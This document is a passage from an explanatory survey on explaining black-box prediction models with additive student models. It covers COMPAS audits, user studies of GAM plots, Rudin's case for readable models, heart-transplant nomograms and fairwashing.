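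Because race hardly improved the predictions, they hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. They reason that the missing subscales are highly correlated with race, so race should have helped if those subscales mattered much. They reproduced the large effect of race that ProPublica had found in its regression, but argue that an accurate model containing race doesn't prove that COMPAS depends on it. For each model they built with race, they found one without it that was almost as accurate.

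However, a small improvement in average error can hide a noticeable gap between groups. If the defendants formed two equal racial groups and race were unrelated to their other features, the linear model's improvement from 0.573 to 0.562 would correspond to a gap of roughly 0.22 in the raw score. Four years of age make the same difference among young defendants. The result is therefore compatible with a racial gap large enough to matter to a defendant, whether it comes from race itself or from the missing items.

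The reconstruction also relies on assumptions that Rudin and colleagues acknowledge can't be verified without access to the model. They fitted the general score's age curve to 100 people and the violent score's to 92, all with no known criminal history. They had no data on the vocational and substance-abuse items, so they could not confirm that these people also had the lowest possible values on those items.

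Rudin, Wang and Coker's result on criminal history illustrates the difficulty. After subtracting the age term, they found that both COMPAS scores depended only weakly on criminal history, whereas the student's curve for prior offences was close to the outcome model's. The vendor, then called Northpointe, replied that COMPAS counts arrests, not charges. In their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), they repeated the analysis with arrests and found a somewhat clearer relationship. They now thought cleaner data might reveal the dependence.

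Northpointe also called the published formula an informal description for practitioners, and said that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues take this as a sign that the company does transform age, as they had conjectured. If so, neither a linear model nor broad age groups would have described the score properly, and Tan and colleagues' choice of an additive form was sensible.

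Errors in the inputs add another uncertainty. Rudin and colleagues list people with long records and very low scores. One had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including attempted robbery with a deadly weapon, and the lowest possible violence score. Someone may have typed the wrong number into the questionnaire, or the score may depend on the record less than one would expect. If the number was mistyped, the audit data differ from the inputs COMPAS used, and no student could reproduce that score from the public record.

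The two analyses disagree less about race than they seem to. The student shows that, among people with similar public records, COMPAS gave higher scores to Black defendants than the outcomes warranted. Rudin and colleagues doubt that race, or any proxy for it beyond age and criminal history, is an important input. Both could be right, particularly if modest differences in the missing questionnaire items explain the gap. The full questionnaire answers, or permission to query the model, would do much to settle the question. The question still matters in practice, since *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* evaluates four years of the tool's use at a jail in New Mexico.

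### Audits with query access

Two audits from 2026 avoided the problem of missing inputs because the researchers could query the models. In the kidney study described earlier, Han and colleagues wrote the prompts themselves, so the race term in their additive student could not stand in for an unrecorded input. The patients were imaginary and had no outcomes on which to train an outcome model, so the researchers judged the race terms against current medical knowledge.

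Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, tested whether an audit describes the model and whether its findings are true of patients. They trained eight clinical models on 11,749 patients from an international stroke trial and made 24 flawed copies. Some flaws lowered the predicted log-odds by 1.0 for a subgroup of patients, others reversed the effect of an established risk factor, and others added an implausible step. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, then audited each of the 32 models three times. It had access only to their predictions and was not told that some had been altered.

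The audits described the models well. The language model's surrogates closely matched the clinical models (see the previous section), and the language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A simple script that searched for these three kinds of flaw found all 24. The language model also reported many other problems. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 reports, and 60% of them failed a test set in advance. Most of the failures described something that was in the model but too small to count, usually a small step in a tree-based model. About 15% of all 1,089 reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model at all.

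The results were much worse for patients. The language model listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight unaltered models. Liu and Yang added each one to a regression on the outcome, using patients who had joined the trial later. A relationship passed if it had the predicted direction and an interval that excluded zero. Only 11% passed, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. Some real but weak relationships may have failed for lack of data. Still, a relationship that a surrogate correctly recovers from a clinical model is usually not a discovery about patients.

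A larger share of the relationships, 33%, held up when they were first checked against the training patients' outcomes. This check serves the same purpose as an outcome model. A regression scan that used those outcomes but not the clinical models did almost as well after the same check, with 30% holding up.

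## What people can learn from an additive student

Studies of interpretability measure several abilities. A lender's analyst may read an income curve correctly and see that predicted risk stops falling at 40,000. She may be able to predict the model's output for a new applicant, which researchers call forward simulation. She may also trust the model about as much as it deserves. People can have any one of these abilities without the others. Even someone who can read and predict a distilled student perfectly may still be wrong about the teacher.

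### Six displays of one network

Tan and colleagues tested 50 people, either PhD students in science and engineering or college-educated people who had taken a machine-learning course. Each participant saw a display of one student model and answered six questions. All the student models had the same teacher, the large bicycle-rental network. The questions covered which features mattered most, how demand varied with the hour, how the prediction for 11 o'clock would change if the temperature rose from 15 to 20, and where the data contained an error.

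In the first stage, 24 people saw either five curves or a four-level decision tree that used the same five features. In the second, 14 people saw either two curves or a two-level tree, using only hour and temperature. In the third, 12 people saw either a linear model with two features or a set of five overlapping rules. Tan and colleagues don't give the size of each group, but nearly all their percentages fit an even split at each stage, into groups of 12, 7 and 6. The table adds the implied number of people in brackets.

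| Task | Five curves | Four-level tree | Two curves | Two-level tree | Linear model | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked the top two features | 75% (9) | 58% (7) | 100% (7) | 86% (6) | 83% (5) | 0% |
| Ranked all five features | 45% (5) | 0% | – | – | – | 0% |
| Described the two daily peaks | 75% (9) | 0% | 57% (4) | 0% | 0% | 67% (4) |
| Computed the change in prediction | 33% (4) | 25% (3) | 14% (1) | 100% (7) | 83% (5) | 0% |
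| Found the data error | 33% (4) | 8% (1) | – | – | – | 0% |
| Average minutes taken | 11.7 | 17.5 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 14.9 |

The 45% is the exception because it fits five people out of 11 but no whole number out of 12, so one person's ranking may be missing.

Several of the differences could easily be due to chance. If curves and trees worked equally well, Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about two in three for a gap at least as large as nine against seven, and about one in three for one at least as large as four against one. The difference in time is also uncertain. Times for the four-level tree had a standard deviation of 14.8 minutes, so a few slow readers could have produced the difference.

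The result for ranking all five features is stronger, with a probability of between 1% and 4%, but the scoring may have favoured the curves. Tan and colleagues based the correct order on the sizes of the additive student's contributions and on importance scores for the tree. Five of the tree's 12 readers made the most common mistake, swapping the last two features, season and working day, so one close call explains much of the 0% result.

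The curves' clearest advantage was in showing a pattern. Nine of the 12 people with five curves described the morning and late-afternoon peaks in demand, and five of them mentioned commuting or the rush hour. None of the 12 people with the four-level tree did. Seven described a single rise and fall over the day, and the other five thought that demand rose with the hour. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand studies.

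Small trees were better than curves for calculating how a prediction changed. All seven readers of the two-level tree got the change right, compared with one of the seven who had two curves. Chance would produce a gap that large about once in 200 studies. People with a small tree can read the predictions at its leaves, whereas people with a curve have to judge two heights by eye and subtract. The advantage disappeared with four-level trees. Only five of the 19 people who used curves got this question right, although all 19 had some training in machine learning. The curves helped people describe the student's behaviour much more than they helped them calculate changes in its predictions.

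The linear student was the quickest to read, and five of its six readers computed the change exactly. All six also said that demand rises with the hour, which is true of the linear student but not of the network, whose two peaks a straight line cannot show. The changes they computed were also the student's rather than the network's. The study therefore tested how well people understood the students, and no participant had to predict the network's output.

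### Doctors and risk curves

Most other studies have used additive models trained on outcomes. Their findings about how people read the curves should carry over to student models, since the plots look the same. But the curves in those studies came from the model being explained, so participants did not have to consider how faithfully they represented a separate black box.

Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, tested 12 doctors from a German university hospital. The researchers had trained a model on recorded outcomes to predict death in hospital from data on the first 48 hours of intensive care. The model had 34 curves and 34 heat maps. After a ten-minute video, each doctor examined four of each.

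The doctors read off individual values correctly 91% of the time. Their interactive display showed values under the cursor, which may partly explain why they did so much better than Tan and colleagues' participants. Reading one value is also easier than computing a change. The doctors correctly judged 83% of yes-or-no statements about the plots, such as the claim that a breathing rate of 35 carries less risk than one of 30. Guessing would give 50%, so if the doctors guessed whenever they did not know, they knew the answer about two thirds of the time. Their median rating of their understanding was "certain".

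Hegselmann and colleagues asked the doctors whether each plot should stay in the model, and the doctors hardly agreed at all. Their agreement was 0.01, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Some doctors kept most of the plots and said they would treat the model's output with caution, while others kept only those that matched their medical knowledge.

If a curve in the student contradicts medical knowledge because the black-box teacher does, deleting the curve makes the explanation less faithful and leaves the teacher unchanged. A doctor who finds such a curve has to report the problem to whoever maintains the teacher.

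### How much a reader can take in

A student of the pneumonia network has 46 curves, which is a lot to read, and one remedy is to show fewer. On the bicycle data this reduced accuracy only a little. The student's error against the true rentals rose from 0.98 with all 12 features to 1.07 with five curves and 1.14 with two. Accuracy fell more in the hospital study. A model with 714 features ranked a random patient who died above a random survivor 87.2% of the time, compared with 85.0% for the version that Hegselmann and colleagues considered small enough to review. Even that version had 68 plots, of which the doctors saw eight.

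The shape of a curve also affects how hard people find it to read. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) asked 57 people to rate the mental effort that 144 curves required. The unlabelled curves came from splines, trees and neural networks fitted to outcomes in real datasets. The number of kinks, meaning peaks and troughs, explained 86.4% of the variation in the average ratings. The ratings measured perceived effort, not understanding. The participants were also better than average at reading graphs, because the study had excluded the 26 of 83 recruits who did not answer every question correctly on a short test about line graphs.

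An analyst can reduce kinks with a heavier smoothing penalty or fewer bins. Hegselmann and colleagues recommend fewer bins because they found that the default of 256 produced spikes and made some bins too narrow to see or to find with a cursor. However, smoothing a student is safe only if its fidelity to the teacher barely changes. If fidelity falls further, the smoothing may have removed kinks that were present in the teacher.

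There may be no single best level of detail. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) fitted 92 additive models to bicycle rental data, with similar accuracy but different numbers of features, heat maps and bins. An algorithm chose a version for each of 53 people with management experience, based on their ratings of earlier versions, and settled on 44 different versions in total. Another 55 people received a version at random. Everyone then wrote five insights for a bicycle company, which Rosenberger and colleagues scored from 0 to 6. The average score was 1.82 with a personalised version and 1.88 with a random one. Both groups rated the models' usefulness at almost 6 out of 7, yet most of the insights only described the plots.

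Pairwise terms are harder to use because they spread a feature's effect over several plots. In one model of bicycle rentals with pairwise terms, the hour had a curve and seven heat maps. Moving from 8 to 10 am on a working day lowered the prediction by 257 to 430 rentals in 90% of cases, depending on the other features. No single plot shows that range, and a reader would have to look up and add eight differences to get the figure for one case.

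*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* tested this with 25 people, using models fitted to outcomes. Participants answered questions about how the prediction changes with the hour, once from separate curves for each region and once from a single curve with heat maps. They got 54% right with the regional curves and 34% with the heat maps. When asked how long the hour takes to lower the prediction, they scored 40% and 12%. The 13 participants who called themselves advanced or expert did no better with the heat maps, scoring 31% on them and 65% on the regional curves. The study did not balance the order of the two displays across participants, so practice may account for part of the gap.

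The doctors, by contrast, did about as well on heat maps as on curves. But each of their questions concerned only one plot, whereas the questions about the hour required people to combine several. A heat map is probably manageable alone but hard to use when it is one of eight. Some doctors did complain that the heat maps were faint and had no clear borders.

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the heat maps from common methods are too irregular for practitioners to check against what they know. He instead restricts each pairwise term to a single smooth hill, which may be steeper on one side. On six benchmarks, these models were about as accurate as standard GAMs and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pairwise terms. A student built this way would be easier to inspect, but it would misrepresent any interaction in the teacher that a few hills cannot approximate.

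Correlated features also add to the work. The intensive-care model had separate plots for the total score on a coma scale and for its parts. A doctor would have had to combine the eye-response plot with the plot for the total to find the effect of a patient's eye response.

### Trusting the display too much

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied whether data scientists notice problems planted in census data on income. For example, the researchers changed the recorded age to 38 for a tenth of the high earners, which produced a spike at 38 in the age curve. Eleven data scientists explored the data with either a GAM trained on the outcomes or SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model.

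On average, the 11 participants noticed 2.5 of six issues but rated their confidence in their understanding at 5.6 out of 7. Only four questioned the age spike. One participant who used the GAM said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

In a follow-up survey of 197 people, those shown the GAM read the plots more accurately and with less effort than those shown SHAP. But across both tools, only about 2% could accurately explain what the vertical axis of a feature's plot measured, which for the GAM is the feature's contribution in log-odds. Nearly half misunderstood it, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions or the true labels.

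For about half the participants, Kaur and colleagues rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, especially if they had the GAM. Yet few voiced suspicion, and they were no less willing to deploy the model. Across all groups, about two thirds of participants rated the model ready to deploy. More experienced participants and more accurate readers gave lower ratings.

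These participants overlooked faults that were visible in the plots. Poor fidelity is harder to notice because the curves don't show it. The COMPAS student's curves, for example, look no different from those of a much more faithful student.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, directly varied how correct explanations were. Their 200 participants learned to predict how a simulated AI would classify time series, using highlights that marked the part of each series behind the decision. The study used no student or trained model, so the researchers could set how much of the highlight was correct. Predictions were worse at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants predicted much better than chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong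 pattern when asked what the AI used.

People's ratings of their own understanding were related to their performance only when the highlights were fully correct, so with flawed explanations, asking people how well they understood the AI did not identify those who had misunderstood it. The finding is exploratory, from about 50 people per group, and a 70% correct highlight has no equivalent in R². Still, it gives little reason to expect readers to detect a poor student model on their own.

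An analyst can make some of the misfit visible by adding a point to the curve's plot for each case, equal to the teacher's output minus the student's constant and its other contributions. In the four-case example, the student's contribution for $x_1=1$ is 1.5, but the points would lie at 1 and 2 because of an interaction that the curve doesn't show. Confidence bands don't reveal this misfit, because they show how much the student's curve would vary between samples, and a student can be stable but still unfaithful to the teacher.

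## Explaining a black box or replacing it

A student may misrepresent its teacher, and its readers may not notice. A lender could avoid both problems by making its decisions with a readable model in the first place. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known case for doing so. The argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation that matched the black box on every possible input would be the same function, and nobody would need the original.
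2. An explanation that doesn't match it everywhere is wrong about some inputs.
3. On tabular data with meaningful features, a readable model is often as accurate as a black box.
4. People who make high-stakes decisions should therefore use the readable model.

### What an imperfect explanation is worth

The first step is right about models that are too complicated to understand. If a GAM reproduced the pneumonia network exactly, the hospital could use the GAM instead. But Rudin also counts secret models as black boxes, and these can be simple. The student that Tan and colleagues trained on the stop-and-frisk score recovered its weights exactly. If the police had used such a score and kept it secret, the student would have been a perfect explanation, and outsiders would still have needed it because they could not have made the police replace the score with it. Rudin notes that COMPAS, judging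 by its documentation, would also be readable if its owner published it.

The second step is true by definition, but Rudin draws a strong conclusion from it. She argues that if an explanation agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, so people can trust neither the explanations nor the black box. However, an analyst with access to the teacher can compare its output with the explanation's for each applicant and withhold the explanation where they differ. A poor explanation doesn't make the teacher untrustworthy, since a hospital may have good evidence from past patients that a network predicts well, even if no readable model can imitate it.

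In another respect the 90% figure is too generous, because two models can agree for different reasons. Rudin's example is a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history alone. Both are correlated with race, so an explanation based on race could match most of the predictions while giving a false account of how the model made them. Rudin suggests calling such explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends", and both terms fit an additive student's curves. If the analyst reports that fidelity is imperfect, the imperfection need not mislead someone who reads the curves as a summary.

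Some of Rudin's objections have little to do with fidelity. An organisation that keeps a black box and adds an explanation has two models to troubleshoot instead of one. Staff also have more chances to mistype something when a score has many inputs. If each of 130 inputs had a 1% chance of error, as Rudin supposes for COMPAS, about 73% of questionnaires would contain at least one mistake. With only the 26 questionnaire items documented for the general score, the figure would be 23%. Replacing the black box with a three-input model would nearly eliminate such mistakes, but distilling it would not reduce them.

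### Whether a readable model is as accurate

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. On the Broward County data, COMPAS was no more accurate than three rules based on age, sex and the number of past offences. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked for a black box with an explanation. Interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes, and an additive model that Rudin had worked on won a prize.

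Rudin also gives a general reason to expect such results. A finite dataset usually leaves many models with almost the same accuracy, called the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a readable model. Vidal and Ferry likewise see this multiplicity as a chance to choose a more transparent model without losing accuracy. But multiplicity doesn't guarantee a readable model. If an outcome depends on the product of two independent features that each average zero, every accurate model has to contain that interaction, so no sum of single-feature curves will be in the set.

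Benchmarks are less favourable to additive models. *TabArena* (2025) ranks models on tabular datasets with Elo ratings, which are based on head-to-head results. After tuning and averaging several versions of each model, the explainable boosting machine had a rating of 1,292, compared with 1,532 for LightGBM, a library for boosted trees, and 1,569 for the best neural network. The 240-point gap means LightGBM should win about 80% of its comparisons with the explainable boosting machine. The best method on each dataset had, on average, 14.4% less error than the explainable boosting machine and 8.3% less than LightGBM. With default settings, these two models had almost the same rating (1,202 and 1,206), so much of LightGBM's lead came from tuning and averaging.

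The gap between additive models and the best black boxes has probably grown since Rudin wrote. On 51 datasets, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports a rating of 1,866 for the tabular foundation model of that name and 1,362 for tuned LightGBM. *TabAbax* (2026), a report on another foundation model, gives TabPFN-3.5 a similar lead. These ratings can't be compared with those from earlier years.

How much this matters varies by field. *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) reports an average AUC of 0.857 for plain logistic regression on 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks from medicine. Two boosted-tree models with fixed settings scored 0.853 and 0.854, and the foundation model TabPFNv2.6 scored 0.870. On small regression datasets, an explainable boosting machine with interactions chosen by TabDistill ranked above XGBoost's boosted trees but below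 TabPFN.

Benchmarks also keep each dataset fixed, which Rudin considers unrealistic. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by interpreting its models, finding faults in the data and correcting them.

The choice of readable model matters too. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared nine readable methods on 137 regression datasets and seven on 79 classification datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression performed best in regression, but no method was consistently best in classification. Finding one readable model inaccurate therefore doesn't show that the problem needs a black box.

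### Three numbers to compare

Rudin's third premise holds for some problems and fails for others, so an organisation has to test it on its own data by measuring the teacher's accuracy, the student's fidelity to the teacher, and the accuracy of an additive model trained directly on the outcomes. Even Rudin accepts using black boxes to find out what level of accuracy is possible.

The three numbers are connected. With $F$ for the teacher's output, $S$ for the student's and $Y$ for the outcome, the typical errors satisfy

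$$\text{RMSE}(S,Y)\le\text{RMSE}(S,F)+\text{RMSE}(F,Y)$$

A student that stays close to an accurate teacher must therefore be accurate too. Since the student is a sum of curves, a model of the same form trained well on the outcomes themselves should be able to do at least as well. If that model does much worse, the cause is its training or a shortage of outcome data, not the additive form.

The table applies this reasoning to a lender's model. The scores are invented, with accuracy as AUC and fidelity as R².

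| Teacher's accuracy | Outcome model's accuracy | Student's fidelity | Likely reason | Course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.97 | A sum of curves is enough | Replace the teacher |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | The teacher's interactions don't improve its accuracy | Replace the teacher, but expect many individual decisions to change |
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.97 | The outcome model is poorly trained or short of data | Retrain it, or use the student as the predictor |
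| 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.70 | Interactions matter | Add pairwise terms, then weigh any remaining loss |
| 0.74 | 0.80 | Any | The teacher is a poor model | Replace the teacher |

In the second row, the two models are equally accurate overall but disagree about many applicants. Some people whom the old model would have accepted will be refused, and the student's curves won't explain the old decisions well. The lender may still prefer the readable model, but it should examine the applicants the models disagree about before switching.

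If nobody has trained an outcome model, the student's accuracy indicates what an additive model can achieve. On the pneumonia and credit data, Tan and colleagues' student models were as accurate as their teachers, which favours replacement. On bicycle rentals, the student was much less accurate than the network, even with pairwise terms. A company that needs accurate rental forecasts would have good reason to keep the network and treat the curves as a partial description.

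Many cases fall in between. In the comparison by Selbæk and Hammer, the black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917 and the GAM had 0.900. An advertiser might give up readability for that difference, while a hospital might prefer a slightly less accurate model whose mistakes doctors can find.

### Students and models trained on outcomes

The third row of the table raises the possibility that a student predicts outcomes better than an additive model trained on them directly. With unlimited data and a perfect teacher, it could not. Suppose that the teacher's output is exactly the expected outcome for each case. The outcome is then $Y=F+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ averages zero whatever the features are. For any additive function $h$,

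$$E[(Y-h)^2]=E[\varepsilon^2]+E[(F-h)^2]$$

The noise term doesn't depend on $h$, so the curves that best fit the outcomes are also the curves that best fit the teacher. Any difference in accuracy has to come from the teacher's errors or from limited data.

Limited data can favour the student because the teacher's outputs are smoother than the labels. Suppose 10% of applicants in some income band default. Each label is 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3, so the average of $n$ labels has a typical error of $0.3/\sqrt{n}$. If the teacher's outputs in that band are all too high by 0.05, the student's will be too, however many rows it has. The labels become more reliable than the teacher once the band contains more than 36 applicants. If the teacher is too high by only 0.01, the band must contain more than 900. The student's advantage should therefore be greatest with few labels and a good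 teacher.

A lender with 2,000 repaid or defaulted loans and 50,000 recent applications could also train the student on all 52,000. This helps the student learn the teacher's curves more precisely, but it doesn't correct the teacher's errors.

There is some evidence that students can do better than models trained on labels, though it doesn't come from additive models. Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Pocket Foundation Models*, distilled tabular foundation models into boosted trees on 153 classification datasets. XGBoost had an average AUC of 0.872 when trained on labels and 0.882 when distilled from a teacher that scored 0.908. In the study of health data, LightGBM improved from 0.853 to between 0.862 and 0.865. Neither study gave the students extra unlabelled rows, so the gains must have come from the better targets. These targets contained more information than one dataset's smoothed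 labels, because the teachers had already been trained on many other tables.

A foundation model used as a teacher takes the labelled table as input each time it makes a prediction, so if a row is already in that table, the teacher's output is almost exactly that row's label. A student trained on such outputs learns nothing beyond the labels. To avoid this, Tanna and colleagues split each table into five parts and had the teacher predict each part from the other four. They also trained the student on a mix of the teacher's outputs and the true labels, weighted 70% and 30%. Both choices make sense for accuracy, but they mean the student doesn't describe one fixed teacher. To explain a model in use, an analyst should train the student on that model's outputs, preferably for new rows.

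The same experiments contain evidence against distillation. The gain over CatBoost, another boosted-tree library, averaged 0.011 on datasets with at most 21 features and 0.001 on those with more. On an internet advertisements dataset with 1,558 features, CatBoost scored 0.978, the teacher 0.972 and the student 0.950. Students that were small neural networks averaged an AUC of 0.863 over five datasets when trained on labels, compared with 0.829 when trained with the full distillation procedure.

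In Tan and colleagues' test on a synthetic function, direct training worked better than distillation for additive models, but the function was additive and the model had plenty of data. A GAM also benefits less from smoother targets than boosted trees do, because its restricted form already averages out much of the noise. An organisation with few labels could train a GAM each way and compare the two on held-out outcomes.

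### Translating heart-transplant models

*Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues, September 2026) combines a teacher with true outcomes to predict death within a year of a heart transplant. A nomogram is a chart that gives points for each of a patient's characteristics and converts the total into a risk. The data covered 50,356 adults who received hearts in the United States between 2000 and 2022, of whom 10.0% died within a year.

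Pigot and colleagues trained models on 32,543 transplants from 2000 to 2016, made their design choices on 8,558 from 2017 to 2019, and tested the resulting models on 9,255 from 2020 to 2022. The test was demanding because the patients had changed. The share in intensive care before the transplant rose from 29.5% in the training years to 55.1% in the test years.

There were five source models. One was IMPACT, a published clinical score with 12 inputs. The others were a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost, each with the same 22 inputs. The conversion method, called PRiSM, has two main steps:

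1. It reads a curve for each feature and a surface for each pair of features from the source model, in log-odds. The curves are centred partial dependence curves, and the method subtracts them from the surfaces. With 22 features, this gives 22 curves and 231 surfaces.
2. It fits a logistic regression to the actual deaths, using the heights of those curves and surfaces as inputs. A penalty on the weights sets many of them to zero, which removes the corresponding terms.

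With $\phi$ for the functions from the first step and $\beta$ for the weights from the second, the nomogram's prediction is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_i\beta_i\,\phi_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}\beta_{ij}\,\phi_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

The source model determines the shape of each effect, and the outcomes determine which effects remain and how much they count.

Pigot and colleagues decided in advance that a nomogram would pass if it kept more than 90% of its source model's ability to rank patients better than chance. They calculated

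$$T=\text{AUC}_{\text{nomogram}}-0.9\times\text{AUC}_{\text{source}}-0.05$$

and required the whole 95% confidence interval for $T$ to lie above zero. Chance is an AUC of 0.5, so $T$ is positive exactly when the nomogram keeps more than 90% of the source's lead over 0.5. The table gives the results for the test years. The last column compares each nomogram with a spline-based GAM trained directly on the outcomes, which had an AUC of 0.645.

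| Source model | Source AUC | Nomogram AUC | Terms | $T$ (95% interval) | Nomogram minus GAM (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPACT | 0.619 | 0.630 | 9 | 0.023 (0.011 to 0.034) | −0.015 (−0.030 to 0.000) |
| Logistic regression | 0.620 | 0.625 | 21 | 0.017 (0.012 to 0.022) | −0.020 (−0.028 to −0.012) |
| Neural network | 0.645 | 0.646 | 30 | 0.016 (0.010 to 0.021) | 0.001 (−0.003 to 0.005) |
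| Random forest | 0.642 | 0.641 | 22 | 0.013 (0.006 to 0.020) | −0.004 (−0.014 to 0.006) |
| XGBoost | 0.646 | 0.644 | 26 | 0.012 (0.008 to 0.017) | −0.001 (−0.007 to 0.005) |

All five nomograms passed. The margin was fairly lenient, since a nomogram of XGBoost could have had a true AUC as low as about 0.631 and still kept 90% of the lead, but the largest actual loss was 0.003. The nomograms from the three machine-learning models showed no detectable difference from the GAM or from an explainable boosting machine trained on the outcomes, which scored 0.647. All three did better than a neural additive model, which builds its curves from small neural networks and scored 0.615. Pigot and colleagues caution that they set no margin for equivalence, so these comparisons can detect a difference but cannot show that there is none. The interval for the neural network's nomogram is narrow enough to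 rule out a large difference.

Shorter nomograms did less well. With a heavier penalty, the five nomograms had between 5 and 11 curves and no pairwise terms, and none passed. Two of them, from logistic regression and XGBoost, passed after the shapes of their remaining curves were relearned from the outcomes, which meant the source model contributed only the choice of features. The one from XGBoost had 11 curves and an AUC of 0.646, the same as XGBoost itself.

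Unlike distillation, PRiSM uses the outcomes to correct some of the source model's mistakes. IMPACT predicted about 56% more deaths than occurred in the test years, while its nomogram predicted only about 16% more. A hospital would welcome that correction, but an auditor who took the nomogram as a description of IMPACT would underestimate how much IMPACT overpredicts deaths. The pass criterion measures accuracy, not fidelity, so these results don't establish that the nomograms explain their source models.

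They do suggest that this task didn't need a black-box teacher. The GAM trained on outcomes was as accurate as the best source models, within the precision of the test, and its 22 curves were no harder to read than most of the nomograms. A teacher is more useful when a hospital wants to carry over what an existing model has learned, or has a published score that it cannot retrain. (A black box did help all the models here in one way, because Pigot and colleagues used a separate XGBoost model to choose the 22 features from 56 candidates.)

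The result may not carry over to tasks where prediction is easier. One-year survival after a transplant is hard to predict from registry data, and no model in the study scored above 0.65. When the features contain so little information about the outcome, complicated models have few reliable interactions to learn. In the bicycle data, by contrast, the features predict rentals well.

### When outsiders cannot replace the model

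A hospital or lender can compare the three numbers and switch models, but an auditor, a journalist or a refused applicant usually can't. Rudin acknowledges that companies can profit from secret models and sees policy as the only remedy. One proposal is to forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker one is to make organisations that introduce a black box report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The public could then compare the outcome model's accuracy with the teacher's.

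Where no such rule applies, outsiders have to work with explanations, and even a partial one can expose an error. Rudin mentions a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. She says that even an explanation of the black box would have revealed the problem. In the credit network described earlier, a curve that sloped the wrong way led the analysts to a fault that their queries confirmed for most applicants. The student didn't have to be right everywhere, since the analysts used it only to decide where to look. When an auditor cannot query the model, as with COMPAS, there may be no way to find out whether a suspicious curve reflects a fault in the model.

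A student whose curves look acceptable is much weaker evidence, particularly if the model's owner supplied it. *Fairwashing* (2019) showed that an owner can choose a surrogate that makes a model look fairer than it is. An auditor can make this harder by choosing the test cases independently, so that the owner can't pick cases on which the surrogate looks good. The auditor can also require the owner to report fidelity, which exposes a surrogate that differs widely from the model. The owner should report fidelity for each group separately, since a high average can hide a poor match for a small group.

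Neither precaution is sufficient. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that misleading surrogates can also match the black box on cases their makers didn't use. They propose measuring how much unfairness varies among all high-fidelity surrogates. If some look fair and others don't, a single fair-looking surrogate is little evidence that the black box is fair. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender approves men more often than women can compare approval rates in the model's own outputs, without using a surrogate.
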